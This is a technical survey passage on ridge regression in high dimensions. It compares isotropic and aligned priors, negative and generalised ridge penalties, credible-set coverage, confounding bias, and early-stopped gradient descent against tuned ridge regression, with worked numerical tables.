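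The length of β doesn't have to be known in advance. With σ² = 1, ‖y‖²/n − 1 estimates ‖β‖², and Dicker proves that using this estimate in the penalty adds an error of order 1/√n at most, again with p/n away from 1. Although the calculation treats the weights as random, the resulting method is asymptotically as good at every fixed β as any estimator that rotates with the data.

For features with unequal variances, *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) uses a much smaller prior, which takes a fixed vector and flips the sign of each coordinate at random. The flips preserve the coordinates' sizes, and the cross terms average to zero even for a given training set. The resulting lower bound on the average bias matches the paper's upper bound up to a constant factor. At least one sign pattern has a bias at least as large as the average, so no upper bound that uses only the coordinates'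 sizes can improve on the paper's by more than a constant factor.

### A penalty for the average or for the worst case

The two criteria can recommend different ridge penalties. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* works out both, for a fixed number of features and a growing number of samples. The true weights are assumed to be of order 1/√n, so that bias and variance remain comparable. Writing b = √n β, the excess risk is approximately 1/n times

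λ² bᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹b + tr[(Σ + λI)⁻¹Ω(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ].

For independent noise of constant variance, Ω = σ²Σ. Other choices of Ω allow for noise that is correlated over time or whose variance depends on the features. More data determine Σ and Ω more precisely, but not b.

Averaging over an isotropic prior turns the first term into a trace, while taking the worst case over all b with ‖b‖ ≤ B turns it into B² times a largest eigenvalue. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no direction is worse than another, and the two criteria give the same penalty when B² equals the prior mean of ‖b‖². If b has no bound, the worst-case criterion gives a penalty of zero, which is ordinary least squares.

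With unequal variances, the penalties differ. The table applies the approximation with σ² = 1 to ten features, five with variance 1.8 and five with variance 0.2. Both B² and the prior mean of ‖b‖² are 10.

| Penalty λ | n × average risk | n × worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.65 (best in the worst case) | 4.19 | 4.24 |
| 1 (best on average) | 4.05 | 4.50 |

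The worst-case criterion leads to less shrinkage here, because all the signal could lie in a direction where shrinkage does the most harm. The choice between the two criteria matters far less than whether to shrink at all.

In the paper's simulations with ten uncorrelated features, leave-one-out cross-validation had about 20% more excess risk than the worst-case penalty. But the worst-case penalty used the exact length of b, which an analyst would not know, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

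### Credible sets

A posterior also provides credible sets, which are regions that contain β with a stated posterior probability. Averaged over the prior, a 95% credible set contains the true β 95% of the time, but for a fixed β the proportion can be very different.

Suppose each of 1,000 least-squares coefficients equals a true weight plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/1,000, and the prior also gives each weight variance 1/1,000. The posterior mean halves every coefficient, and the 95% credible ball around it has a squared radius of 0.537. If the vector β of true weights has ‖β‖² = 1, which is the prior mean of ‖β‖², the ball contains β in about 97% of data sets. If ‖β‖² = 1.5, the squared distance from the posterior mean to β is typically 0.625, and the ball contains β in fewer than 1 in 10,000 data sets. The prior puts nearly all its probability on values of ‖β‖² close to 1,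 with a standard deviation of only 0.045.

Estimating the prior variance from the data would fix this example, but Freedman shows that the problem can persist even when the prior is right. He extends Lindley and Smith's setting to infinitely many weights, with noise variance 1/n and, in the leading case, prior variance 1/i² for the i-th weight. By Freedman's formulas, seven eighths of the posterior variance of the squared distance between β and the posterior mean comes from noise, and one eighth comes from the randomness of β.

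In a real problem β doesn't vary, so that last eighth becomes a fixed shift. If the shift is upward by two of its standard deviations, a 95% credible ball contains β only about 84% of the time. The shift changes with the sample size. For almost every β drawn from the prior, it exceeds any given multiple of its standard deviation in both directions, each at infinitely many sample sizes. Freedman adds that similar conclusions apply to models with a large but finite number of parameters. The mismatch largely disappears if the prior variances fall exponentially.

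Under this prior, the squared error of the posterior mean is of order n^(−1/2) for almost every β, but Freedman also examines the exceptions. Arbitrarily close to any β there are vectors for which the squared error is of order n^(−ρ), with ρ as small as one likes. Such a vector can agree with β in its first million coordinates and then decay more slowly than typical draws from the prior. The prior gives these vectors probability zero, but most vectors, in the topological sense, have errors that shrink arbitrarily slowly along some sequence of sample sizes.

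### Treatment effects

An average can also conceal an error that is positive for some β and negative for others. Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, studies a case where this matters in practice. An analyst wants to know the effect θ of a dose A on an outcome y, and has p background features that may influence both:

y = θA + xᵀβ + noise

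A = xᵀφ + noise

If both noise variances are 1 and the analyst regresses y on A alone, the estimate of θ is off by φᵀΣβ/(1 + φᵀΣφ), because people who receive high doses differ from the others in ways that also affect the outcome.

Analysts often give β and φ independent isotropic Gaussian priors by default. Two independent random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so φᵀΣβ is close to zero. Linero proves that under these priors the selection bias is approximately normal with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/p. The analyst has therefore unintentionally assumed almost no confounding, and each additional feature makes that assumption stronger.

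One might hope that the data would correct this. In the proportional regime they don't. Linero gives φ an isotropic Gaussian prior with expected squared length τ², and lets β be ωφ plus an independent vector from the same prior, so that ω controls the confounding. The analyst fits θ without a penalty and β with ridge penalty λ. The estimate of θ then has the limiting bias

ω (1 − λv) / (1 − (λ − η)v), with η = γ/τ²,

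where v = v(−λ) is the companion transform from the risk formulas.

With Σ = I, γ = 2, τ² = 4 and λ = 0.5, v is 0.5616 and the bias is 0.72ω. Ignoring the features gives a bias of 0.80ω, so adjusting for all of them by ridge regression removes only a tenth of this bias. Collecting more samples doesn't help if the number of features grows in proportion. If ω were equally likely to be positive or negative, the bias would average to zero over many studies, but the bias in each study would still depend on its own ω.

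Linero addresses the bias by adding the predicted dose xᵀφ as a regressor, with φ estimated from the data, so that the prior no longer rules out a strong relation between β and φ. When there are more samples than features, unpenalised least squares also removes the bias, but it has the higher variance that ridge regression was meant to avoid. The bias is smaller when the features are strongly correlated, and Linero identifies Σ = I as a particularly unfavourable case.

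## When the true weights line up with the features

An isotropic prior rules out any systematic relation between the true weights and the features, much as the default priors in Linero's problem rule out confounding. But such a relation is often plausible. If a few underlying factors drive both the features and the response, the true weights will be largest along the features' high-variance directions. To allow for this alignment, the prior needs a general covariance Σ_β in place of (r²/p)I.

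### Two distributions

The noise part of the risk doesn't involve β, so it stays the same. To describe the bias, Hastie and colleagues use two distributions over the eigenvalues of Σ. The first, H, gives each of the p eigenvalues probability 1/p. The second, G, gives the j-th eigenvalue probability βⱼ²/‖β‖², where βⱼ is the component of β along the j-th eigenvector. G is therefore the distribution of β's squared length across the eigenvalues. When β is random, this probability becomes E[βⱼ²]/r². Under an isotropic prior, E[βⱼ²] is r²/p for every j, so G equals H.

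Wu and Xu derive the limiting risk of ridge regression for a general Σ_β. With v = v(−λ), the companion transform from the isotropic formulas, their result is

σ² + excess risk → [σ² + r² ∫ s/(1 + vs)² dG(s)] / [1 − γ ∫ (vs/(1 + vs))² dH(s)].

The value of v comes from the same fixed-point equation as before, which involves H but not G. Along a direction with feature variance s, ridge regression recovers on average a fraction vs/(1 + vs) of the true component and misses 1/(1 + vs). The integral in the numerator adds up the squares of the missing parts, weighted by feature variance. It appears next to σ² because a missed part of the signal disturbs the rest of the fit as noise does. The denominator lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by it makes both terms larger. In simulations with 300 samples and 600 features, the formula matched the measured risk closely.

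Hastie and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for a fixed β and finite n and p. For ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty, the error of the approximation shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2). For the minimum-norm interpolator they prove only n^(−1/7), although they expect the true rate to be n^(−1/2) there too. (They write the interpolator's risk in terms of c₀ = v(0)/γ. For Σ = I this is 1/(γ(γ − 1)), but the paper prints the reciprocal.)

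### Strong and weak features

Richards and colleagues study a case simple enough to work out by hand. Half of the features are "strong", with variance 4, and half are "weak", with variance 1. There are two features per sample, so γ = 2. (The paper treats general variances; these values keep the numbers simple.)

Without a penalty, v(0) = 1/√(4 × 1) = 1/2. The interpolator then recovers two thirds of each strong component and one third of each weak one. A unit of squared weight on the strong features leaves an error of 4 × (1/3)² = 4/9, and a unit on the weak features leaves 1 × (2/3)² = 4/9. The two are equal, so the distribution of the weights over the blocks makes no difference. The denominator of the risk formula is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 4/9, and the excess risk is

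r² + 1.25σ²

for every alignment. This coincidence is special to γ = 2 with blocks of equal size.

How good that risk is compared with predicting zero depends on the alignment. Predicting zero has an excess risk of 4r² if all the signal is in the strong features, 2.5r² under an isotropic prior, and r² if all the signal is in the weak features. Without noise, the interpolator therefore removes 75%, 60%, and 0% of this error, respectively.

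The alignment also determines whether a penalty helps. For γ = 2, equal blocks and feature variances ρ₁ and ρ₂, Richards and colleagues differentiate the risk at λ = 0 and find that a small positive penalty raises it if

(r²/σ²) · ρ₁ρ₂/(√ρ₁ + √ρ₂)² · [(φ₁√ρ₁ + φ₂√ρ₂)/(√ρ₁ + √ρ₂) − 1] > 1.

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the prior variances of the weights in the two blocks, divided by their average. If a share w of the expected squared length of β is in the strong features, then φ₁ = 2w and φ₂ = 2(1 − w). For variances 4 and 1 the condition becomes

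(2w − 1) · r²/σ² > 6.75.

Under an isotropic prior, w is 1/2 and the left side is zero, so a small penalty helps at every signal-to-noise ratio. If all the signal is in the strong features, a small penalty does worse than fitting the noisy data exactly once the ratio exceeds 6.75. If three quarters of the signal is there, the threshold is 13.5.

### Negative penalties

If a small positive penalty raises the risk, a small negative one lowers it. For γ > 1, the ridge estimator is Xᵀ(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹y/n, which still makes sense for negative λ as long as −λ is below the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. In the two-block example, that eigenvalue tends to about 0.31. The penalty multiplies the minimum-norm fit along a sample direction with eigenvalue s by s/(s + λ). This factor is less than 1 for positive λ and greater than 1 for negative λ, so a negative penalty makes the fit overshoot the training responses.

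Kobak and coworkers had measured negative best penalties on real data before there was a general theory of when they occur. Wu and Xu supply one by taking the two parts of the risk separately. The noise part falls as λ rises, over the whole permitted range. The bias depends on how the average squared weight changes with feature variance:

- If it increases with feature variance, the bias rises with λ from λ = 0 onwards. With little enough noise, the best penalty is negative.
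- If it decreases with feature variance, the bias falls as λ rises to 0 and is still falling there. The best penalty is positive even without noise.
- If there is no trend, the best penalty is γσ²/r², as under an isotropic prior.

In the two-block example without noise, the best penalty is about −0.17 when the signal comes entirely from the strong features, and it lowers the excess risk from r² to 0.95r². When the signal comes entirely from the weak features, the best penalty is about 2.3 and the excess risk falls to 0.90r². Shrinkage helps in the second case because the interpolator fits much of the weak features' effect with the strong features.

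Wu and Xu also prove that the best penalty is never negative when γ < 1. In that case, least squares without a penalty has no bias, so a negative λ can only add bias, and it also increases the error from noise.

Why would anyone want less shrinkage than none? The reason is that with more features than samples, the low-variance features already act as a penalty. Suppose that p₁ strong features carry all the signal, and that there are also p₂ independent weak features with a small variance τ, where p₂ is much larger than n. The weak features contribute to XXᵀ/n an n × n matrix that is very nearly κI, with κ = p₂τ/n. Ridge regression on all the features with penalty λ therefore makes almost the same predictions as ridge regression on the strong features alone with penalty λ + κ. If the prior on the strong weights is isotropic, the best total penalty is p₁σ²/(nr²), and so the best λ is

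p₁σ²/(nr²) − κ.

This is negative whenever the weak features shrink the estimate more than the noise requires. Noise in the features acts as a ridge penalty, an idea that Hastie and colleagues trace to work by Webb and Bishop in the mid-1990s. Richards and colleagues used this effect deliberately by adding pure-noise features to a regression problem, tuning their variance and fitting the minimum-norm interpolator. As the number of added features grew, the interpolator's risk approached that of tuned ridge regression on the original features.

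### Many noisy measurements of a few factors

In the two-block model, the division into strong and weak features is simply an assumption. Hastie and colleagues give a model in which it arises naturally. The response depends on d hidden variables z, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of some combination of them:

y = θᵀz + ξ

xⱼ = wⱼᵀz + uⱼ

The hidden variables and the measurement noise uⱼ have variance 1, and each wⱼ has length 1. In the version they solve, d eigenvalues of Σ equal 1 + p/d, the others equal 1, and β lies in the span of those d leading eigenvectors. Adding features makes the hidden variables easier to infer because the measurement noise averages out. The interpolator's risk therefore falls steadily as γ increases beyond 1 and is lowest in the limit of large γ. With isotropic features and a correctly specified model, the risk instead tends to that of predicting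 zero.

They also found that at large γ the smallest penalty they tried worked best, even with noisy responses. The implicit penalty explains this. When p is much larger than n, the measurement noise adds about (p/n)I to XXᵀ/n, while the hidden variables contribute (p/d)ZZᵀ/n, where the rows of Z are their values in the n samples. Dividing both terms by p/d shows that the interpolator behaves like ridge regression on the hidden variables with penalty d/n. The best penalty for that regression would be (d/n) · Var(ξ)/‖θ‖². In their simulation n/d was 20, ‖θ‖ was 1 and ξ had standard deviation 0.1, so the best penalty was 0.0005. The implicit penalty was already 0.05, so adding any positive penalty could only make predictions worse.

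### Inflating the interpolator

A negative penalty is not the only remedy for too much implicit shrinkage. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, multiplies the minimum-norm interpolator by a constant c greater than 1. The risk is a quadratic function of c, and its minimum is at

c = E[β̂ᵀΣβ] / E[β̂ᵀΣβ̂].

With isotropic features and no noise, β̂ is the projection of β onto the span of the training samples, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the best c is 1. Noise increases only the denominator, so some shrinkage helps.

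Freeman studies Gaussian features in the limit where p/n tends to infinity. If every eigenvalue of Σ is small compared with tr(Σ)/n, inflation helps for large n exactly when

βᵀΣ²β/βᵀΣβ > (1 + σ²/βᵀΣβ) · tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ),

provided the noise variance is the same for all samples. The left side is the average feature variance, weighted by how much each direction contributes to the signal. For a typical β from an isotropic prior, it is close to tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), so any appreciable noise makes the condition fail. Inflation thus requires more alignment than an isotropic prior would produce.

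If the leading eigenvalues are of order tr(Σ)/n, the improvement can be large. In one of Freeman's examples, the total feature variance is p, and n strong directions each have variance qp/n. Suppose q = 1/8, all the signal lies in the strong directions, and there is no noise. For very large p/n, the interpolator recovers only about 11% of each strong component, and its excess risk is 80% of that of predicting zero. Multiplying the interpolator by the best c, 4.9, lowers this to 44%. The best c is smaller than 1/0.11 because scaling up the interpolator also magnifies the errors that spill over from one direction into another.

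Inflation multiplies the fit by the same factor in every sample direction, while a negative ridge penalty enlarges it most in the directions with the smallest sample eigenvalues. In the example above, if the prior is isotropic within the strong block, the best ridge penalty (which may be negative) does at least as well as inflation, because it amounts to optimal ridge regression on the strong features. But in Freeman's simulations with a single strong direction, inflation did better than a negative penalty for all four feature distributions tried, and on real data the ranking varied. Inflation may have done well in the simulations because one number is enough to correct the shrinkage when there is only one strong direction.

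To choose c without knowing β, Freeman splits the data into parts, fits an interpolator to each part except the last, and adds up the fits. They don't need averaging because in such high dimensions each recovers only a small portion of β. Freeman then estimates c by regressing the held-out responses on the predictions.

### More than one peak

Under an isotropic prior, additional samples never increase the interpolator's bias. The averaged bias is (r²/p) tr(ΠΣ), where Π projects onto the directions orthogonal to the samples, and a new sample can only remove a direction from that set. This argument fails when the true weights align with the features, because tr(ΠΣΠΣ_β) can rise as Π shrinks.

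Richards and colleagues find a second peak where n equals the number of strong features. Suppose again that half the features are strong and half are weak, but the strong ones now have variance 10,000 and the weak ones have variance 1. The table gives the interpolator's risk beyond the usual peak at γ = 1.

| γ = p/n | Noise part | Bias, all signal weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.0σ² | 2.7r² |
| 2 | 50σ² | 50r² |
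| 3 | 2.0σ² | 3.0r² |

At γ = 2 there are as many strong features as samples. The columns of X for those features form a square matrix with some very small singular values, and the weak features add too little implicit penalty to keep its inverse from becoming very large. The peak in the noise part depends only on Σ, so it occurs under any prior. The peak in the bias occurs because the signal in the weak features acts as noise when fitting the strong ones. Even with noiseless responses, the interpolator is then 50 times worse than predicting zero.

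Wu and Xu find a similar peak for principal component regression, which fits least squares using only the leading eigenvectors of Σ. Its risk spikes when the number of retained components reaches n. If the weights tend to be smaller where the features vary more, the risk falls steadily as one retains more components past n.

### Isotropy depends on the coordinates

Whether a prior is isotropic depends on the units in which one measures the features. If a length in metres becomes a length in centimetres, its values grow by a factor of 100 and its weight shrinks by the same factor, with no effect on the responses. More generally, if Σ_β is invertible, let

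x̃ = Σ_β^(1/2) x and β̃ = Σ_β^(−1/2) β.

Let Σ be the feature covariance and Σ_β the prior covariance of β, assumed invertible. Define x̃ = Σ_β^(1/2)x and β̃ = Σ_β^(-1/2)β. Then x̃ᵀβ̃ = xᵀβ, and the covariance of β̃ is the identity. Every prior with an invertible covariance is therefore isotropic in suitable coordinates, but the feature covariance changes from Σ to Σ_β^(1/2)ΣΣ_β^(1/2).

Analysts routinely change coordinates when they standardise features to unit variance. For uncorrelated features, this multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its feature. An isotropic prior on the original weights then becomes one with variances proportional to the original feature variances. So the prior can't be isotropic both before and after standardisation unless all the features had the same variance to begin with.

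The change of coordinates also leads to the optimal estimator. In the new coordinates the prior is isotropic, so if the weights and noise are Gaussian, the best estimator is ordinary ridge regression with penalty σ²/n. In the original coordinates, this means minimising

‖y − Xb‖²/n + (σ²/n) bᵀΣ_β⁻¹b,

whose solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ_β⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This is a form of generalised ridge regression that penalises the weights more heavily in directions where the prior variance is smaller. When Σ_β = (r²/p)I, it becomes ordinary ridge regression with penalty λ*.

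Ayme and Loureiro prove that the same estimator is the best linear rule for any prior with second-moment matrix Σ_β, Gaussian or not. A linear rule predicts the response at a new point x by a combination Σᵢ lᵢyᵢ of the training responses, with coefficients that depend only on the features. Its error is (Σᵢ lᵢxᵢ − x)ᵀβ + Σᵢ lᵢεᵢ, and the average of the squared error over the weights and noise is

‖Σᵢ lᵢx̃ᵢ − x̃‖² + σ² Σᵢ lᵢ².

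The best rule thus balances reconstructing the new rescaled feature vector from the training ones against keeping the coefficients small. Minimising over the lᵢ gives ridge regression on the rescaled features. Σ_β need not be invertible, because directions with zero prior variance drop out.

In the noiseless two-feature example, the minimum-norm fit has an average excess risk of 0.512 under the prior diag(0.8, 0.2) and 1.088 under diag(0.2, 0.8). The best linear rule lowers these to 0.376 and 0.8.

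The gain can be much larger in the two-block model. The next table lists the excess risk, again for strong and weak variances of 4 and 1 and γ = 2, with σ² = 1 and r² = 20. The best ordinary ridge penalty is in brackets.

| Method | All signal strong | Isotropic | All signal weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting zero | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| Best ordinary ridge | 20.91 (−0.11) | 21.14 (0.10) | 18.14 (3.2) |
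| Best generalised ridge | 8.46 | 21.14 | 4.00 |

When all of the signal is in the strong features, allowing a negative penalty improves the fit by less than 2%, but knowing which directions carry the signal cuts the risk by more than half. In such extreme cases, the optimal estimator discards half of the features. If 80% of the squared length of β is in the strong features, the best generalised ridge has an excess risk of 17.9, compared with 21.2 for the best ordinary ridge.

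Richards and colleagues point out that the optimal estimator does not interpolate noisy data. A zero or negative penalty can be best only within ordinary ridge regression, where the penalty corresponds to an isotropic prior, which is wrong for these weights.

### Choosing the weights of the penalty

Wu and Xu study the penalty λbᵀWb for a general positive definite matrix W with the same eigenvectors as Σ. If Σ_β shares these eigenvectors too, they prove that W = Σ_β⁻¹ gives the lowest limiting risk once λ is tuned. The best W doesn't depend on the noise level or on the eigenvalues of Σ, because tuning λ accounts for both.

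As λ tends to zero, the estimator becomes the interpolator with the smallest bᵀWb. Gradient descent with a suitable preconditioner also converges to such interpolators. Setting W = Σ_β⁻¹ minimises the bias, while setting W = Σ, which amounts to standardising the features, minimises the variance. In the two-block example, standardising reduces the variance from 1.25σ² to σ². The bias, which was r² for every alignment, becomes 2r² if the signal lies entirely in the strong features, 1.25r² under an isotropic prior and 0.5r² if it lies entirely in the weak ones. If the signal lies entirely in the strong features and W penalises the weak ones ever more heavily, the bias vanishes but the variance diverges, because in the limit only the strong features remain and there are exactly n of them.

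Σ_β is hard to estimate from a single response, since there is only one β. Wu and Xu show that when only the average prior variance f(s) of the weights at each level s of feature variance is known, the best choice is W = f(Σ)⁻¹. If f is also unknown, they suggest trying powers of Σ and choosing among them by cross-validation. In their simulations, some powers did better than ordinary ridge regression, though not as well as Σ_β⁻¹.

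Many responses provide more information than one. Suzuki and Suzuki (2024), in *Optimal Criterion for Feature Learning of Two-Layer Linear Neural Network*, consider m responses that depend on the same features, each through its own weight vector. Here Σ_β is the average of ββᵀ over the m vectors, so it is a property of the problem and can be learned. Their model is a linear network whose first layer changes the coordinates of the features and whose second layer is ridge regression. They choose the first layer by minimising the penalised training error plus a term that limits the effective number of parameters. Without that term, the network could fit the noise by enlarging the features.

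Their bound on the resulting risk involves the eigenvalues μᵢ of Σ_β^(1/2)ΣΣ_β^(1/2). Up to constants, it is

Σᵢ min(σ²/n, μᵢ).

A direction with μᵢ well above σ²/n adds as much to the risk as one parameter does in ordinary least squares. A direction with μᵢ well below σ²/n isn't worth estimating, so it adds its whole signal μᵢ. They prove that no estimator can improve on the sum of these contributions by more than a constant factor when the noise is small and the eigenvalues decline fast enough. They also give examples in which their method's risk tends to zero but ordinary ridge regression's does not. They acknowledge that practitioners do not use this criterion to train networks.

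Ayme and Loureiro bound the risk of the best linear rule in similar terms, without requiring a fast decline. For any feature distribution it is at least

(σ²/n) Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + σ²/n).

For Gaussian features, replacing σ² in this expression with σ² plus three times the total signal Σᵢμᵢ gives an upper bound. The two bounds can be far apart when p is comparable to n. In the first column of the last table, they are 0.99 and 60, and the exact value is 8.46.

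### When ordinary ridge regression is good enough

Ordinary ridge regression benefits from alignment automatically because it shrinks high-variance directions less than low-variance ones. The gain in the table was small because the strong features had only four times the variance of the weak ones.

Liang and Tan (2024), in *On Ridge Estimation in High-dimensional Rotationally Sparse Linear Regression*, study a signal confined to the d leading eigenvectors of Σ, with d much smaller than n. If these directions were known, least squares on them alone would have an excess risk of about σ²d/n. Suppose that the signal and noise have fixed strength, and that there are a few times n remaining directions, all with the same variance. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty then achieves a risk of order d/n if and only if the ratio of weak to strong variance is at most of order d/n. For 10 strong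 directions and 1,000 samples, the weak variances must be no more than about 1% of the strong ones, up to a constant factor. With many more weak directions, the ratio must be even smaller.

They call such a signal "rotationally sparse" because it occupies few directions but may involve every original feature. The lasso achieves a comparable rate, up to a factor of log p, when only a few original weights are nonzero. Rotating the features destroys ordinary sparsity but preserves rotational sparsity.

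### Isotropic results that change

Several results from the isotropic theory need replacing when Σ_β is general:

| Isotropic prior | General Σ_β |
|---|---|
| The best ridge penalty is γσ²/r², which is always positive. | The best penalty also depends on Σ and on the alignment. For γ > 1 it can be zero or negative. |
| With Gaussian weights and noise, no estimator beats tuned ridge regression. | Generalised ridge regression with Σ_β⁻¹ is optimal instead. |
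| New samples never increase the interpolator's averaged bias. | New samples can increase it when n is close to the number of strong features. |
| At the best penalty, prediction risk determines estimation error for given γ, r² and σ². | The relation also depends on the alignment. |

The last row refers to Dobriban and Wager's inaccuracy principle. As the noise tends to zero, the principle implies that the interpolator misses a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the squared length of β, whatever Σ is. In the two-block example with γ = 2, that fraction is one half. Without an isotropic prior, the interpolator's prediction error is still r² for every alignment, but it misses a third of the squared length if the signal is all in the strong features and two thirds if it is all in the weak ones.

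Results that concern only the noise part, such as the peak at γ = 1, hold for every prior. Patil and Du's result that more data do not hurt tuned ridge regression also holds, since it does not assume an isotropic prior. Every isotropic formula for tuned ridge regression applies to the optimal generalised ridge once one replaces Σ by (p/r²)Σ_β^(1/2)ΣΣ_β^(1/2).

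## Which training method wins under which prior

Generalised ridge regression is the best method when the prior covariance Σ_β is known, but analysts seldom know it. In practice they choose among standard methods such as ridge regression, gradient descent with early stopping, preconditioned descent and principal component regression. Published comparisons of these methods reach opposite conclusions, largely because they assume different priors.

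### Early stopping as shrinkage

Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, moves towards the unpenalised fit and falls short of it if stopped early. Along a sample eigenvector with eigenvalue s, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised coefficient by s/(s + λ), while gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ after k steps of size η. For very small steps, the gradient descent factor becomes 1 − e^(−ts), as in gradient flow, where t = ηk is the training time.

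Both methods shrink low-variance directions the most, and they behave similarly if t = 1/λ. The table shows the fraction each method keeps when t and λ are both 1.

| Sample eigenvalue s | Ridge | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

In strong directions, what ridge regression misses falls only like λ/s, while what gradient flow misses falls exponentially.

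One can also express this difference as a difference between priors. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani show in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that gradient flow at time t is the Bayes estimator for Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior with variance (σ²/n)(e^(ts) − 1)/s along each sample eigenvector. For ridge regression the corresponding variance is σ²/(nλ) in every direction. With t = λ = 1, the variance for gradient flow is 1.7 times as large as for ridge regression at s = 1 and 13 times as large at s = 4. Early stopping therefore suits true weights that are large where the features vary most. (This prior depends on the training features, so it describes the estimator and is not a model of how the weights arose.)

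### The 1.69 bound

Ali and colleagues compare the two methods at matched settings, t = 1/λ. Their proof for the estimation error ‖β̂ − β‖² uses two inequalities, with x = ts:

e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)

1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x).

By the first inequality, gradient flow misses no more of the signal in any direction than ridge regression does. By the second, it lets in at most 1.2985 times as much noise. Squaring gives 1.6862, so gradient flow has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge regression for every β, X and t. The same argument applies to the prediction error at the training points.

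For predictions at new points, the proof needs the isotropic prior, which removes the cross terms described earlier. At a fixed β, the bias of gradient flow is

βᵀ e^(−tΣ̂) Σ e^(−tΣ̂) β.

The squared bias in gradient flow's out-of-sample risk, averaged over the prior, is (r²/p) tr(Σ e^(−2tΣ̂)). This is because moving the last factor in a trace to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so the two factors of e^(−tΣ̂) combine into e^(−2tΣ̂). The corresponding matrix for ridge regression, (I + tΣ̂)⁻², has the same eigenvectors as e^(−2tΣ̂), so one can compare the two matrices eigenvalue by eigenvalue, and the 1.69 bound follows again.

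For a fixed β and a fixed training set, the bound on excess risk can fail. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.95, but are uncorrelated in the training sample, with variances 1 and 3. Let β = (1, −2), with no noise and t = λ = 1. The true weights minus the ridge estimates are (0.5, −0.5), and these errors nearly cancel in prediction because the features almost always move together. Gradient flow has smaller errors, (0.37, −0.10), but they cancel less well, so its excess risk is 0.076, three times the 0.025 of ridge regression. Such a training set is very unlikely, but the bound on estimation error holds for every β and every training set.

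The isotropic prior gives a tighter bound when both methods are tuned. The averaged risk of gradient flow at its best stopping time is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge regression at its best penalty. In a simulation with 500 samples, 1,000 isotropic features and r² = σ² = 1, the ratio was 1.0036.

### Why early stopping narrowly loses under an isotropic prior

All of the methods above keep some fraction g of the unpenalised coefficient in each sample direction. Under an isotropic prior, a direction with sample eigenvalue s > 0 and true feature variance wᵢ contributes

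(r²/p) wᵢ { λ*/(s + λ*) + [(s + λ*)/s] · (g − g*)² }

to the averaged excess risk, where λ* = γσ²/r² and g* = s/(s + λ*). The contribution is smallest at g = g*, which is the fraction that ridge regression with penalty λ* keeps.

Gradient flow keeps the same fraction of a direction as tuned ridge regression if it stops at time ln(1 + s/λ*)/s, where s is the direction's sample eigenvalue. This time is shorter for larger s. With λ* = 1, for example, it is 0.40 for s = 4 and 0.69 for s = 1. Since all directions share one stopping time, gradient flow can match tuned ridge regression only if all the nonzero sample eigenvalues are equal. In the two-feature example with one noisy observation, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 5 and λ* is 2. Gradient flow reaches the optimal fraction, 5/7, at t = 0.25, and both methods have an averaged risk of 1.29.

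Stark and Steinberger prove the corresponding result for actual gradient descent steps: apart from degenerate cases, the averaged risk of unpenalised descent is strictly higher than that of tuned ridge regression. (They state the strict inequality for every step size, but large steps allow exceptions. With λ* = 1, nonzero sample eigenvalues 3 and 8, and η = 1/6, two steps leave (1/2)² = 1/4 and (−1/3)² = 1/9 of the two components, exactly as ridge regression does.)

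Gradient flow stopped at its best time usually has only slightly higher risk than tuned ridge regression. In the running example with isotropic features, γ = 2, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the limiting excess risk is 2.58 for gradient flow stopped at its best time, 2.56 for tuned ridge regression and 3 for the minimum-norm interpolator.

Stark and Steinberger's other main result is about gradient descent on the ridge objective. If λ ≥ λ* and the step size is at most 1/(s₁ + λ), where s₁ is the largest sample eigenvalue, then the averaged risk falls at every step and approaches the risk of ridge regression with penalty λ. This follows from the formula above. Without a penalty, the kept fraction in each direction rises from zero past g* to 1, so the error first falls and then rises. With a penalty of at least λ*, the fraction rises towards s/(s + λ), which is no larger than g*, so every step brings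 it closer to g*. At each step, the bias falls by more than the variance rises.

This matters for large data sets because one descent step takes on the order of np operations, while an exact ridge solution takes about min(n, p) times as many. Stark and Steinberger advise setting the penalty to an estimate of λ* and running descent for as long as computing time allows, with no stopping rule.

### Gradient descent without the isotropic prior

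Which method wins changes when the signal can have any distribution over the eigenvectors of Σ. For this setting, *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every ridge penalty λ ≥ 0, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has at most a constant times the excess risk of ridge regression. On some problems, the advantage of gradient descent over even the best ridge penalty grows like a power of n.

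The proof sets an upper bound for gradient descent against a known lower bound for ridge regression. With 1/t in place of λ, the two have the same form. Both contain the effective penalty

λ + (sum of the small eigenvalues of Σ)/n,

whose second part is the implicit penalty from low-variance features. The matching argument breaks down if the penalty is so small that ridge regression has a noise error comparable to σ². Wu and colleagues then stop gradient descent at time zero, which means predicting zero. That is good enough provided the signal βᵀΣβ is at most some multiple of σ², and the constant in the theorem depends on this multiple. The theorem also assumes features with independent, light-tailed components along the eigenvectors of Σ.

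The theorem still relies on a weak symmetry assumption. In one version, β has a prior under which the components of β along the eigenvectors of Σ are uncorrelated but can have any sizes, and the bound holds for all but an exponentially small share of training sets. For a fixed β, Wu and colleagues compare the risk of gradient descent on a typical training set with the risk of ridge regression averaged over training sets. Lucky cancellations like the one in the two-feature counterexample therefore have little effect on the comparison.

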